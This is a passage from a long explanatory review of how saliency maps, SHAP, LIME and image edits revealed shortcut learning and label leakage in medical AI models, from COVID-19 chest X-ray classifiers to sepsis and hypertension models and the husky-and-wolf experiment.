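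Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but many highlighted other features. On one negative film, the map marked both the lungs and the laterality marker, a letter indicating left or right. On one positive film, the brightest areas were the two bottom corners, outside the lungs, and on another, the only highlighted region was the diaphragm. Across the four repositories, the maps often highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative sources. They also highlighted image edges, the outline of the heart, and arrows and other annotations, which occur only in GitHub-COVID because its films come from published figures.

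When the map highlights an arrow that an author drew on a figure, readers can easily tell that it isn't a sign of disease. A highlighted diaphragm is harder to interpret. DeGrave and colleagues noted that radiologists do not routinely look there for COVID-19, and judged that the highlighting probably reflected differences in how patients stood and the direction of the X-ray beam. This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on their knowledge of radiology and the data, since the map shows only location.

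The maps also did not show the size of the effect. Their colours show percentiles of importance, so the most important pixels are bright on every map, even if they contributed little to the log odds. Expected Gradients scores are additive, so one could in principle sum them over a marker to get its total contribution, but the team instead measured effect sizes by editing the X-rays.

Earlier work had found that saliency maps for medical classifiers often fail to highlight the diseased area, and some researchers blamed the maps. The Washington team suspected the classifiers instead, because an accurate map would not highlight the lungs if the network did not use them to make its prediction.

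To test whether the highlighted pixels affected the predictions, the team took 100 films that a network had classed as negative, found the 10% of pixels with the largest scores, and replaced them with the same pixels from the average positive film. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose more than when the team replaced the same number of randomly chosen pixels, and the difference was far too large to be chance. (The supplementary note at one point gives the direction as "more negative", which is presumably a slip, since it contradicts the note's own prediction and the accompanying figure.) The test is fairly easy to pass, however, because each pixel's score includes its difference from the background. Pixels with high scores therefore tend to have unusual brightness, and replacing them changes the film more than replacing random pixels does. The result supports the view that the highlighted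 pixels matter as a group, but it doesn't show that any particular marker does.

### Redrawing negative films as positive ones

The next method did not use attributions at all. The team trained a CycleGAN, a set of networks that learns to convert images of one kind into images of another without needing matched pairs. One network, G, turns negative films into positive-looking ones, and another, F, does the reverse. Each has an opponent, called a discriminator, that learns to tell converted films from real ones, and G and F train to fool their opponents. This alone would allow G to produce any convincing positive film, whatever film it received. A further penalty prevents that by requiring a round trip to end where it began:

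L_cyc = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a negative film and y a positive one. Because the converted film must contain enough information to recover the original, G tends to change only what distinguishes the two groups. Comparing a film with its converted version then shows what changed. Training each of these networks took about a week, compared with about five hours for a classifier.

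When the CycleGAN altered a COVID-negative X-ray to look positive, it made both lungs whiter, and when it altered a positive one to look negative, it made them darker. A radiologist would expect these changes, which means the images contained real signs of COVID-19 that a model could learn. The CycleGAN also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness of the image borders. DeGrave and colleagues expected the technique to reveal more than heat maps, since its training rewards finding every difference between the two groups of images.

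The CycleGAN was a separate network, so its changes to the films could not by themselves show which features the classifiers used. The team therefore ran the classifiers on the converted films. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 for Dataset I and from 0.995 to 0.11 for Dataset II. An AUC of 0.14 means that in 86% of pairs of one originally positive and one originally negative film, the originally negative film scored higher after conversion. The team concluded that the CycleGAN had altered most of the features that the classifiers used. The result supports that conclusion but doesn't show which features mattered, because the CycleGAN changed the lungs, markers and borders together. A classifier that relied only on the lungs could have failed in the same way. The converted films may also differ from the originals in ways too faint for a person to see.

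The team had an even simpler way to find differences between the sources. They averaged all the films in each repository, pixel by pixel, and printed the four average images side by side. Markers that sit in the same place on many films show up in the average as a pale smudge in a corner, and the borders are visibly lighter or darker between repositories. A developer could have made these images before training anything, since they require no classifier or explanation method. They can't show which differences a network uses, so the team relied on heat maps and, more convincingly, edited films for that.

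### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

If a network relies on the marker, moving a marker from a positive film to a negative one should raise the predicted odds of COVID-19. The team chose one positive and one negative film whose heat maps highlighted the marker, swapped the patches containing the markers, and ran the network again. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, because pasting in any patch might slightly change the network's output.

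The heat maps also highlighted the collarbones and shoulders on positive films but not on negative ones, and on positive films the shoulders tended to sit right at the upper edge. The team guessed that the network was using whether shoulders appeared in the top corners. To test this, they moved the shoulder region of a negative film up to the corners, and later repeated this on a second negative film.

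| Change to the film | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film, marker from the negative film | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative film, marker from the positive film | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| Negative film, shoulders moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.0013% | 0.84% |
| Second negative film, shoulders moved | −8.75 | −3.33 | 0.016% | 3.5% |

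These effects are very large on the log-odds scale. The new marker multiplied the negative film's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. Exchanging two small patches reduced the difference between the two films' outputs from 23.86 to 4.38, or by about four fifths. The marker's effect also differed between the films, at 5.63 on one and 13.85 on the other, much as in the marker and opacity example.

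The result looks less dramatic in probabilities. The positive film stayed at almost 99% and the negative film rose only to 49.8%, so neither crossed 0.5. The positive film still ranked above the negative one, so the swap would not have changed this pair's contribution to the AUC. But 0.5 is only a convention, and a poor one when positives are rare. Fewer than 2% of the films in either data set were positive, and 49.8% is about 30 times that share. A hospital using the network to pick out suspicious films would very likely have flagged the negative film after the swap.

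The random patches give a p-value for each change. With r random patches that moved the output further than the real edit did, out of n, it is (r + 1)/(n + 1). For the marker on the positive film, the value is 0.000999, or 1/1,001, which means that none of the 1,000 patches had a larger effect. For the marker on the negative film, 0.005 means that four did. The first shoulder test also gave 0.005 and the second 0.007, or six patches. (For the first shoulder test, the preprint's caption puts the change at 6.57, but the two outputs printed in the figure differ by 6.47. Nothing depends on the difference.)

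These p-values show that the marker mattered more than an arbitrary patch in the same film. They don't measure how often markers matter across films, because the comparison is within one pair that the researchers chose, and the shoulder tests cover only two films. To check how common the highlighting was, the researchers took 100 random films from each data set and sorted them by hand according to whether they had a marker and whether the map highlighted it. Running the swap on each of those films would have better measured how much the networks depended on markers, and it would have been quick.

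The strongest support for the maps' credibility comes from another test in the supplement. DeGrave and colleagues repeated the marker swap on a pair of films whose markers the maps had not highlighted. The output changed by 0.01 on the negative film and 0.09 on the positive one, and random patches often had as large an effect (p = 0.25 and 0.90). In this comparison, then, the heat maps correctly separated the markers that the network used from those it didn't. Neither the average images nor the CycleGAN could have shown this. The comparison still covers only two pairs of films, and a larger one would have been better.

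The shoulder finding also supports the use of heat maps. Radiologists and engineers already suspected that models might rely on text on films, because Zech and colleagues had written about it two years earlier. An auditor who checked only known shortcuts would have covered the text markers but might never have thought to move the shoulders in an image. The average images may have contained the same hint, but the heat maps tied it to the network's output and led directly to an experiment.

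### How much of the performance came from disease

From this evidence, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared on outside data, so they reasoned that this half depended on cues peculiar to the training sources. Some of the remaining half may come from cues that are equally irrelevant but exist everywhere.

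The first step would be enough for the networks trained on Dataset II, which lost 60%. The networks trained on Dataset I lost 47% and kept 53%, so for them the conclusion also depends on at least a small further loss from the second step. Neither step directly measures the share due to shortcuts. Part of the drop may be real skill that did not transfer, which would make that share smaller than it looks. Performance also can't always be divided between causes. In the invented example, a network could reach an AUC of 0.85 from the lungs and 1.00 from the stamp, and if it used both, no single number would be the lungs' share. "Minority" is best read as an informed judgment. The weaker claim, that the networks depended heavily on irrelevant cues, has much better support because the edited films show it directly.

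The second step is also the basis for the study's warning about external tests. The team trained separate networks to recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the beam, and tested them on the other data set. The lowest external AUC was 0.949. A COVID-19 classifier could therefore use either trait at a new hospital about as easily as at the old one. If men were more common among the positive cases in both places, recognising men would raise the classifier's score on an external test. DeGrave gave the Allen School another example, in which a network detects that a patient is elderly and predicts a higher risk of COVID-19. He said the association is not wrong in itself, but it is unexpected and hidden from the doctor, who assumes that the finding is based on the lungs.

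The repositories' statistics allow a check on how much these traits could have contributed. In both data sets, the share of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the positive repository than in the negative one. A rule that ranked every man above every woman would therefore reach an AUC of 0.54 in either data set, so if the networks used sex, it could account for only a little of their external score of 0.76. Relying on beam direction or age would have lowered that score, because both associations reversed between the data sets. AP films were less common in the positive repository in Dataset I but much more common in Dataset II, so a network that had learned to treat AP as a sign of health would be badly wrong on the Spanish films. A rule that used only beam direction in this way would have an external AUC of about 0.23. Patients in the positive repository were older than the others in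 Dataset I and younger in Dataset II.

(The figures for GitHub-COVID include its 96 negative films, so these are approximations.)

The remaining candidate is the patient's position. The team had shown by editing films that the networks responded to it, and they judged from the average images that positives and negatives differed in position similarly in both data sets. Position is the most plausible reason for an inflated external score in this study, but nobody measured how much it contributed. The effect of sex would have been easy to check by scoring men and women separately on the external films, as Zech and colleagues did with hospitals. This removes any benefit from telling men and women apart.

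The warning is logically sound, but the study's own data illustrate it only weakly. The study includes no classifier that passed an external test and that a heat map then revealed to rely on shortcuts. Such a case would have been the strongest support for the abstract's claim that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use.

Heat maps are also poor at showing cues that have no specific location, such as an image's sharpness or contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a later check of several COVID-19 collections, found that these two cues separated positives from negatives in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

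DeGrave and colleagues recommended collecting and processing films to match the patients a system will serve, publishing more detail about where films come from, and training on clinically useful labels, such as a score for the severity of visible disease. In the interview with Physics World, they added that each hospital should contribute both positive and negative cases. Janizek said in the same interview that changing the network's architecture had made little difference, while changing the data had made a large one.

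### Whether hospitals used such models

It is hard to establish whether any of these classifiers reached patients. COVID-Net came from DarwinAI, a company in Waterloo, Ontario. Its makers released it with the warning that it was "by no means a production-ready solution", according to Datanami's *DarwinAI Unleashes COVID-Net* (2020). Later that year, however, DarwinAI and the software company Red Hat announced that they would work together to speed up its deployment to hospitals and other healthcare facilities.

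The Allen School reported evidence that COVID-Net had reached several hospitals, but could not tell whether doctors there used it for patients or only for research. It also counted COVID-Net among "the faulty models", which goes further than the audit did, since the team tested similarly built networks, not COVID-Net itself. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that clinical use of the models they had studied was "rare or nonexistent", though he acknowledged that complete information was unavailable. He pointed out that doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests and that hospitals worried about liability.

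His estimate applies only to models like those audited. Sun, Peng and colleagues ran a different COVID-19 classifier as a decision support system in a prospective study at 12 American hospitals. It made 5,335 predictions in real time, 258 of them for COVID-19 cases.

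## Shortcuts and data errors found in models built on patient records

Variables in a patient record have names, unlike the shoulders and diaphragms in the Washington team's heat maps. An ovarian cancer model that relies on a column called "is_dead" clearly has a problem, but a column for antibiotics or chest X-rays is harder to judge.

### Reading a ranking of patient variables

SHAP gives each variable a separate score for each patient. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such methods local, and methods that give each variable one score for the whole model global. Developers usually turn the local scores into a global ranking by averaging their absolute values over many patients.

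The average size of a variable's Shapley values depends on both how strongly the variable affects predictions and how often it does. Suppose a model predicts hypertension (high blood pressure) for 1,000 people. Age moves everyone's log odds up or down by 0.4. Twenty people take a certain drug, which adds 3 to the log odds. Against a background of all 1,000 people, the drug's Shapley value is 2.94 for those who take it and −0.06 for everyone else, so its average size is 0.12. By this measure, age is more than three times as important as the drug. But for the 20 people who take it, the drug has about seven times the effect of age and multiplies their predicted odds by about 19.

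A row-of-dots plot, like those Lundberg and colleagues use, still shows such a drug. In their model of death among participants in an American health survey, the rare large effects all raised the predicted risk. They took this to mean that there are many ways to die unusually early and few ways to live unusually long. A reviewer can read the plot from the top and check whether a doctor would expect each variable to be there and whether it moves the prediction in the right direction.

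If a column looks wrong, the developer can easily test it by deleting it, retraining the model and comparing the scores. With an image, the developer would have to paint over the suspect part, and the paint itself might affect the output. Free text is harder to check than measurements because programs often turn each word of a doctor's notes into a separate column, and a ranking of a thousand words takes longer to judge than a ranking of nine measurements.

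### Blood-pressure drugs in a model of future hypertension

*Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management* (Grout, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest discovery on patient records. The team, mostly from the consulting firm Accenture, used the records of about 50 million American patients and trained networks to predict who would have a heart attack within three years, or receive a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, hypertension or COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition often caused by smoking). Health services would use the predictions to offer help before people fell ill.

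The team computed SHAP values for 5,000 patients per disease, added up the scores for each record entry, and showed the top entries to a clinician, who could ask for changes to the training. The team made the changes, retrained the model and ran SHAP again, repeating this until the clinician was satisfied.

In the hypertension model, some blood-pressure drugs had high SHAP values even though the team had a rule to exclude patients who took such drugs without a hypertension diagnosis. The rule missed some of these patients because of alternative spellings, coding errors and drugs that were not linked to their category. Many of them probably already had hypertension but lacked the code for it, though some may have been taking the drugs for heart conditions. When a doctor later entered the code, the record showed a new case, and the model's prediction counted as correct even though the patient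 was already being treated for the disease.

Grout and colleagues removed the patients rather than the drug entries and retrained the model. The validation AUC fell from 0.924 to 0.922.

A change of 0.002 in AUC would not have attracted attention, since starting the same network from pre-trained instead of random representations of the medical codes changed its AUC by 0.003. The AUC of 0.924 was not suspiciously high either, because an earlier hypertension model of similar design had reached 0.90 and the team's other three models scored between 0.92 and 0.94. Testing on held-out patients from the same database would not have helped, because their records had the same gaps.

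The AUC can hide a fault like this because it averages over all pairs of patients. If the genuine cases have an AUC of 0.922 and the mislabelled ones outrank every negative, mislabelling about one in 40 positives is enough to raise the overall AUC to 0.924. A health service, however, would contact only the people at the top of the list. On the final model's figures, the riskiest 1% of a million people would include about 3,250 of the 15,600 who went on to be diagnosed. If one in 40 of the 15,600 were already on treatment, and all of those were in the top 1%, they would make up more than a tenth of the model's apparent successes there. These proportions are illustrative, because the team did not report how many patients it removed.

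The team had already searched the data for blood-pressure drugs, but that kind of search finds only the spellings someone thinks to look for. SHAP helped because it ranked the entries by how the model used them, so it could pick up drugs the search had missed. A clinician still had to explain what the drugs meant.

Other questionable entries remained, including chest X-rays among the top predictors of COPD and a fall-risk assessment among the top predictors of a heart attack. Grout and colleagues thought that the X-rays might simply correlate with the likelihood of a COPD diagnosis, and that the fall assessment might be a proxy for old age and frailty. Doctors order chest X-rays when a patient coughs or is short of breath, so the order may reflect a suspicion that later becomes a diagnosis. The fall assessment seems less troubling because frailty is a real feature of the patient, but it would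 mean something different in a hospital that assesses everyone over 65 than in one that assesses only patients who have already fallen.

Models that rely on such entries may perform worse on patients from other places. When the team trained a diabetes model on patients from the rest of the country and tested it on patients from Maryland, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.83. Maryland's patients had shorter records (287 entries on average, against 521) and more disease, so the drop could have several causes, and nobody traced it to particular entries.

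### Variables that contain the answer

The uncoded hypertension patients are a mild case of label leakage. In a severe case, a variable records the outcome itself, leaving the model little to predict. *A leakage-aware and interpretable machine learning framework for ovarian cancer prediction* reports a severe case in data from a large American cancer screening trial. Some variables had unusually high predictive power in an early round of feature selection and explainability analysis. The team inspected them and found that they described what happened after diagnosis, such as whether the participant had died and the number of days until death or the end of the study. It removed eight of them before training its final models.

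The explanation exposed the leak, but anyone reading the column names would have noticed "is_dead". A ranking could even make such a leak look smaller if the attribution were split among eight redundant columns.

Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework for paediatric respiratory disease*, describe a subtler leak. They trained models to sort 1,121 children at an Indian hospital into four diagnoses: wheeze, bronchopneumonia, bronchitis and upper respiratory infection. To limit leakage from the doctors' notes, they first replaced the names of the diagnoses with a neutral placeholder. They then ran SHAP on a preliminary model and found unusually high scores for the text field containing respiratory examination notes, which included phrases such as "wheeze present" and "bronchial breath sounds". After they dropped the field, the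 best final model classified 86% of the test children correctly.

Whether the field was a leak may depend on who uses the model. A doctor listens to a child's chest before making a diagnosis, so "wheeze present" is ordinary evidence, but it is also almost the same thing as the diagnosis "wheeze". A model that turns one into the other doesn't help the doctor who has just written the note, though it could help a nurse who wants a second opinion on recorded findings. In discussing why the models so often missed bronchitis, Shetty and colleagues suggest that findings from listening to the chest, the information they had removed, may need more weight in future versions.

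After dropping the field, they ran SHAP again and were somewhat reassured, because age, breathing rate, blood oxygen and serum bicarbonate (a blood test related to breathing) were among the strongest predictors. They add that SHAP cannot rule out every way a label might leak, and their methods section contains a possible example. The formula printed there replaces a missing measurement with the average among children with the same diagnosis. If the program did this for the test children too, a child who never had the blood test would get a bicarbonate value that revealed the diagnosis. SHAP would then rank bicarbonate highly, and a paediatrician would find the ranking plausible. The surrounding text describes ordinary averages taken from the training data, so the formula may be a misprint, but the ranking alone could not show whether the diagnosis had leaked.

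### Antibiotics as a predictor of sepsis

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Xia and Yang (2026), in *Development of interpretable machine learning models for predicting the probability of sepsis*, built a model for intensive care patients with pulmonary fibrosis (scarring of the lungs). SHAP ranked the SOFA score highest of the model's nine variables, followed by antibiotics and pneumonia. SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) is a bedside score of how badly a patient's organs are failing.

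The sepsis label is partly based on the model's own input variables. Xia and Yang identified sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection and a rise in the SOFA score. Researchers who apply these criteria to hospital databases usually infer a suspected infection from an order for antibiotics along with a laboratory culture. In the training data, 233 of the 234 patients with sepsis had received antibiotics, as had 96 of the 147 without it, so a patient who had received none was almost certain to be a negative case. The paper limits vital signs and laboratory tests to the first 24 hours in intensive care but gives no time window for drugs, so some of the antibiotics may have been given in response to the sepsis that the model was supposed to predict.

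Xia and Yang recognised that the three variables were related to sepsis management. They rebuilt the model without them, repeating variable selection each time.

| Variables excluded | AUC on validation patients |
|---|---|
| None | 0.837 |
| Pneumonia | 0.844 |
| Antibiotics | 0.798 |
| SOFA score | 0.794 |
| All three | 0.703 |

They read the last row as evidence of robustness, since the model still worked moderately well. One can also read it as a loss of 40% of the performance above chance (from 0.337 to 0.203). Removing one variable at a time looks much less harmful, because the remaining variables can partly substitute for the missing one. An auditor who had tested only single exclusions would have concluded that little was wrong.

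They kept all three variables in the main model and put it online as a web tool that asks clinicians to enter whether the patient is on antibiotics. In one of their worked examples, a patient with no antibiotics, a SOFA score of 0 and no pneumonia has a predicted sepsis probability of 0.002. The low SOFA score may justify much of that prediction. But an early warning tool is most useful for patients whose infection no one has noticed yet, and those patients will not be on antibiotics either. The chest drain in the pneumothorax images causes the same problem.

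An external test did not reveal the shortcut. The model's AUC was 0.857 on an older set of patients, but they came from the same hospital, where doctors presumably gave antibiotics for much the same reasons. Testing the model at a distant hospital might not have revealed the shortcut either, because doctors everywhere treat suspected sepsis with antibiotics.

SHAP ranked antibiotics near the top, and the exclusion tests show that Xia and Yang had noticed the connection between antibiotics and the sepsis label. Yet they also suggest that antibiotics may themselves raise the risk of sepsis, citing a study of patients in the 90 days after they left hospital. That may be true, but a label that nearly requires antibiotics would give the variable a high score even if the drugs did no harm.

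### Treatments in intensive care models

Intensive care records contain many traces of treatment that can reveal how sick a patient is, since the sickest patients get the most treatment. *Early mortality risk prediction in critically ill patients with liver cancer* describes a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts death within 28 days. Its developers ranked the variables with SHAP and, after excluding those that might leak the outcome, built a simpler model from the top 12. The exclusion apparently applied only to the simpler model, so the full model would still include the suspect variables.

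*Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness* includes respiratory support in one version of its model, where it dominates the SHAP ranking. Respiratory support is a treatment, so its use reflects a doctor's judgment that the patient could not breathe adequately alone. That judgment is good evidence about survival, but the doctor already has it. Because the paper compares versions with different inputs, readers can at least see where the variable was introduced.

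The same study includes a check that seems to guard against leakage. The team randomly shuffled the outcomes among the patients and evaluated the models again. The AUC fell close to chance (0.548 for one model), and the team took this as evidence that there was no systematic leakage and that the models had found genuine signal.

Shuffling the outcomes can detect some faults, such as copies of a patient's record that appear in both the training and test data, but it can't detect a variable that contains the outcome. For example, in a model that predicts death, the column "is_dead" predicts the outcome perfectly before shuffling. After shuffling, the outcomes belong to the wrong patients, so the column predicts nothing, the AUC falls to about 0.5, and the model passes the test despite the leak.

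### Faults that appear after a model is in use

The data errors described so far were present in training. In *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020), Lundberg and colleagues looked for errors that appear later. They trained a model on one year of records to predict how long hospital procedures last, then ran it on the next three years of records as though the hospital had been using it.

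TreeExplainer's error explanations score each variable by how much it raises or lowers the model's error. A useful variable mostly gets negative scores. If its scores climb above zero, the variable has started to make the model's predictions worse. Plotting the scores by date shows when that happened.

The team planted one fault in the data and found two others. For the last third of the simulated deployment, they recorded procedures in room 6 as if they had taken place in room 13, and the other way round. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the plot for room 6 showed clearly when it began. A fault in one room has little effect on the total. If a room hosts 3% of procedures and the error there doubles, the overall error rises by 3%, which could happen in any month.

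The first real fault showed up as a brief jump in the error due to the variable for general anaesthesia. A temporary configuration problem in the electronic record, which nobody had known about, had left the anaesthesia field blank for some procedures. In the second, the variable for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, gradually became less useful and eventually made the predictions worse. The cause was a change in how long it took to treat the condition by ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, after the hospital's technology and staffing changed.

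The first two problems are errors in the data, and the third is a true relationship that stopped being true, so none of them is a shortcut. They are still good evidence for the method, since the team had not known about two of the three. A simpler check, a weekly count of blank fields, would have caught the anaesthesia problem but not the ablation problem, where the entries were correct and only their relation to the duration had changed. A chart of the model's error for each type of procedure could have caught the ablation problem if someone had thought to split the errors that way. SHAP plots make the split for every variable, so no one has to guess which to check. Someone still has to look at the plots, and with a large number of variables, a few will drift upward by chance.

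### Whether PR and HER2 are shortcuts in breast cancer

Each case above involves a variable that a doctor might distrust on reflection. Borges (2026), however, calls two standard tests shortcuts in *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping*. The model in the study predicts a tumour's PAM50 subtype, a classification based on the activity of 50 genes. Borges trained it on 691 patients using five inputs: age, tumour stage, and whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors (ER), progesterone receptors (PR) and excess HER2, a growth-promoting protein. The model received no gene activity data.

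The audit used an approximation that Borges calls pseudo-SHAP. The program changes one input for every patient, for example from HER2-negative to HER2-positive, keeps the other four the same, and averages the change in each subtype's predicted probability. Like removing the marker and the opacity one at a time, this can assign credit wrongly when inputs act together. Borges compared the results with ordinary SHAP values from an equivalent model, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. Close agreement is unsurprising for a logistic regression with no interaction terms, so it is weak evidence of how well the approximation would work on a neural network or an ensemble of trees.

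Changing HER2 to positive raised the average probability of the "HER2-enriched" subtype by 0.29. Changing PR to positive lowered the probability of the "basal-like" subtype by 0.34. ER, stage and age had little effect. Borges concluded that the model relied too heavily on PR and HER2, and considered this shortcut learning because the model uses these markers in place of molecular data.

The numbers are believable, but they do not support the conclusion. HER2 is a sign of HER2-enriched cancer, and a shortcut is by definition not a sign of the disease. The genes for PR and HER2 are among the 50 that define the subtypes. Clinicians routinely measure both proteins and use them to choose treatments, and Borges acknowledges that both are biologically linked to the subtypes. The model also could not have neglected molecular data, because it was given none. It had only five clinical inputs, so it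 could hardly do better than to use the most informative ones.

Borges also proposes a warning that would go off when the HER2 effect stays above 0.25 across batches of patients. The effect is already 0.29, so the warning would go off from the start, even though the model is behaving as an oncologist would expect. Although the title mentions misclassification, Borges did not measure how well the model separated the subtypes, so the study can't show that relying on the two markers caused mistakes.

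The tiny effect of ER would have been a better target for suspicion. Doctors regard ER as a main dividing line between luminal and basal-like tumours, so one would expect it to matter. The likely explanation is that tumours with one hormone receptor usually have the other, and the regression gave most of the weight to PR. The model might then predict poorly at a hospital that measured PR less reliably, which would be worth testing on a second data set.

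PR and HER2 could be shortcuts in another model. If a company sold a program that claimed to find the subtype from gene activity or a tissue image but actually read the HER2 result from an attached form, buyers would be paying for information they already had. The same marker could have the same SHAP value in both models.

### What decides the matter

Whether a feature is a legitimate predictor or a shortcut often depends on when it was recorded. A sepsis model may fairly use an antibiotic given last month for a urinary infection, but not one given an hour after a doctor wrote "possible sepsis." In a table with a single yes-or-no column for antibiotics, the two patients have the same entry and, if their other entries match, the same SHAP score. To tell them apart, a developer needs to know when the antibiotic was ordered and when the prediction was made, which comes from the hospital's records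 and not from the model.

A variable recorded before the outcome can still be unsuitable for a model's purpose. For example, a chest X-ray ordered in 2017 precedes a COPD diagnosis in 2019, and it may help an insurer estimate next year's costs. It is much less useful to a health service trying to find people whose lungs are deteriorating unnoticed, because someone has already noticed the people who had X-rays.

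Clinicians then have to use their judgement on variables that no rule covers, and that judgement is fallible. In the sepsis model, being female raised the predicted risk. Xia and Yang suggested that men with pulmonary fibrosis may die sooner and so have less time to develop sepsis, but when they checked lengths of stay and times to death, the differences between men and women were small and not statistically significant. In the training data, 42% of the patients with sepsis were women, against 39% of the others, a difference that chance could easily produce. The SHAP plot correctly showed that the model used sex, but it could not show whether the association between sex and sepsis was real.

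## Demonstrations with planted shortcuts, from the husky and the wolf to hospital tags

Nobody knew in advance what the hypertension and sepsis models relied on, so readers can judge their SHAP rankings only by how plausible they look and by what changed when the developers removed something. Other researchers deliberately put a false cue into the training data, train a model on it, and check whether an explanation method highlights the cue. Since they know the right answer, they can score the method.

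Such experiments address a narrower question than an audit does, because a researcher who has planted a hospital tag knows that there is a shortcut, what it looks like and which films have it, whereas an auditor does not know any of this at the start. The best-known planted shortcut is the snow in an experiment with huskies and wolves, and several later papers cite that experiment as though the researchers had found the snow by chance.

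### Making a model depend on a cue

Adding a cue to the training data does not guarantee the model will use it. A network that already reads tumours well may ignore a watermark, even one that matches the label perfectly, and a method that gave the watermark no attribution would then be correct. In an example with cancer X-rays, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) solves this problem by first reassigning labels so that the medical signs predict them less well. Suppose the medical signs then agree with the label on only 60% of films, while the watermark agrees on 95%. A network with accuracy well above 60% must be using the watermark. The added cue must also stay within one part of the image so that researchers can check how much of the attribution falls there.

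Other teams leave the labels alone and check afterwards that the model depends on the cue. They show the model the cue without the object, or add the cue to an image and see whether the prediction changes. These checks detect the shortcut without an explanation method, but someone must have thought of the cue first.

### The husky and the wolf

Ribeiro and colleagues included the husky experiment in the paper that introduced LIME. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Google's Inception network, already trained on ordinary photographs, turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression learned to classify each list as wolf or husky. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or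 pose. The team wrote that it had trained "this bad classifier intentionally", to find out whether people could detect the fault.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers and no explanations. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky on snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which showed the patches of each picture that had most influenced the answer, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the replies and decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

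| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations helped, but 12 students had already suspected the snow after looking at ten photographs, though they all had other guesses as well. Without a comparison group that saw the same photographs twice and no explanations, it is hard to say how much of the change came from LIME rather than from a second look. The ten photographs also included one husky mistaken for a wolf and one wolf mistaken for a husky, both revealing the role of the snow. A test set chosen in the same way as the training photographs would have contained neither mistake, because every wolf would have had snow behind it and no husky would.

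The most famous example of an explanation exposing a shortcut used LIME rather than SHAP and photographs of animals rather than medical data, and the researchers had planted the shortcut. SHAP might well have exposed it too, since it also scores patches by hiding them, but the experiment did not test SHAP.

The same paper contains a better case of discovery, in which nobody had planted the shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort messages from two internet newsgroups, one about Christianity and one about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time. When the team removed many such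 words and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69.0% on the web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues note that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. A simple count of words by newsgroup would also have turned up "Posting", but apparently few people had made one.

### How a staged fault became a discovery

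Later papers usually leave out that the fault was deliberate. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) write that biased data sets "frequently occur in practice", citing a study of a hip fracture model and the husky paper. A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), opens with the example of Ribeiro's team using LIME to show that an Inception network relied on snow to identify wolves. Its appendix lists the experiment beside the University of Washington's COVID-19 audit as evidence that explanations can identify a model's reliance on false cues.

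These sentences are close to accurate. LIME did show the reliance on snow, and the 2022 paper calls the work a demonstration. But Inception only supplied the input features, and it was a regression trained on 20 photographs that relied on snow. A reader who sees the husky example beside the COVID-19 networks will naturally assume that both teams found a shortcut they had not known about.

*LIMEtree* (2020) takes the misunderstanding further by questioning whether the snow was important. It applies LIME to the husky picture with a different classifier, whose possible answers include chihuahua and Eskimo dog. It points out that LIME hides a patch by filling it with the patch's average colour, which for snow is off-white. The "hidden" snow therefore still looks like snow, and hiding it changes the output very little. This criticism of the filling method is sound, and it applies equally to SHAP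 when it hides patches in the same way. But it gives no reason to doubt that the original classifier used snow, because the evidence for that was the choice of training photographs and the 60 further predictions. If the filling affected the original explanation, it probably made the snow look less important than it was.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) uses the deliberately biased husky data set for its original purpose, testing explanations. Participants who saw explanations from Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Occlusion, which hides parts of the image, became significantly better at predicting the model's answers than those in the baseline condition. When the researchers tested the methods on a model's failures on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, none beat the baseline. A method's success with a strong cue chosen by experimenters may therefore be a poor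 guide to its success with the ordinary mistakes of a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

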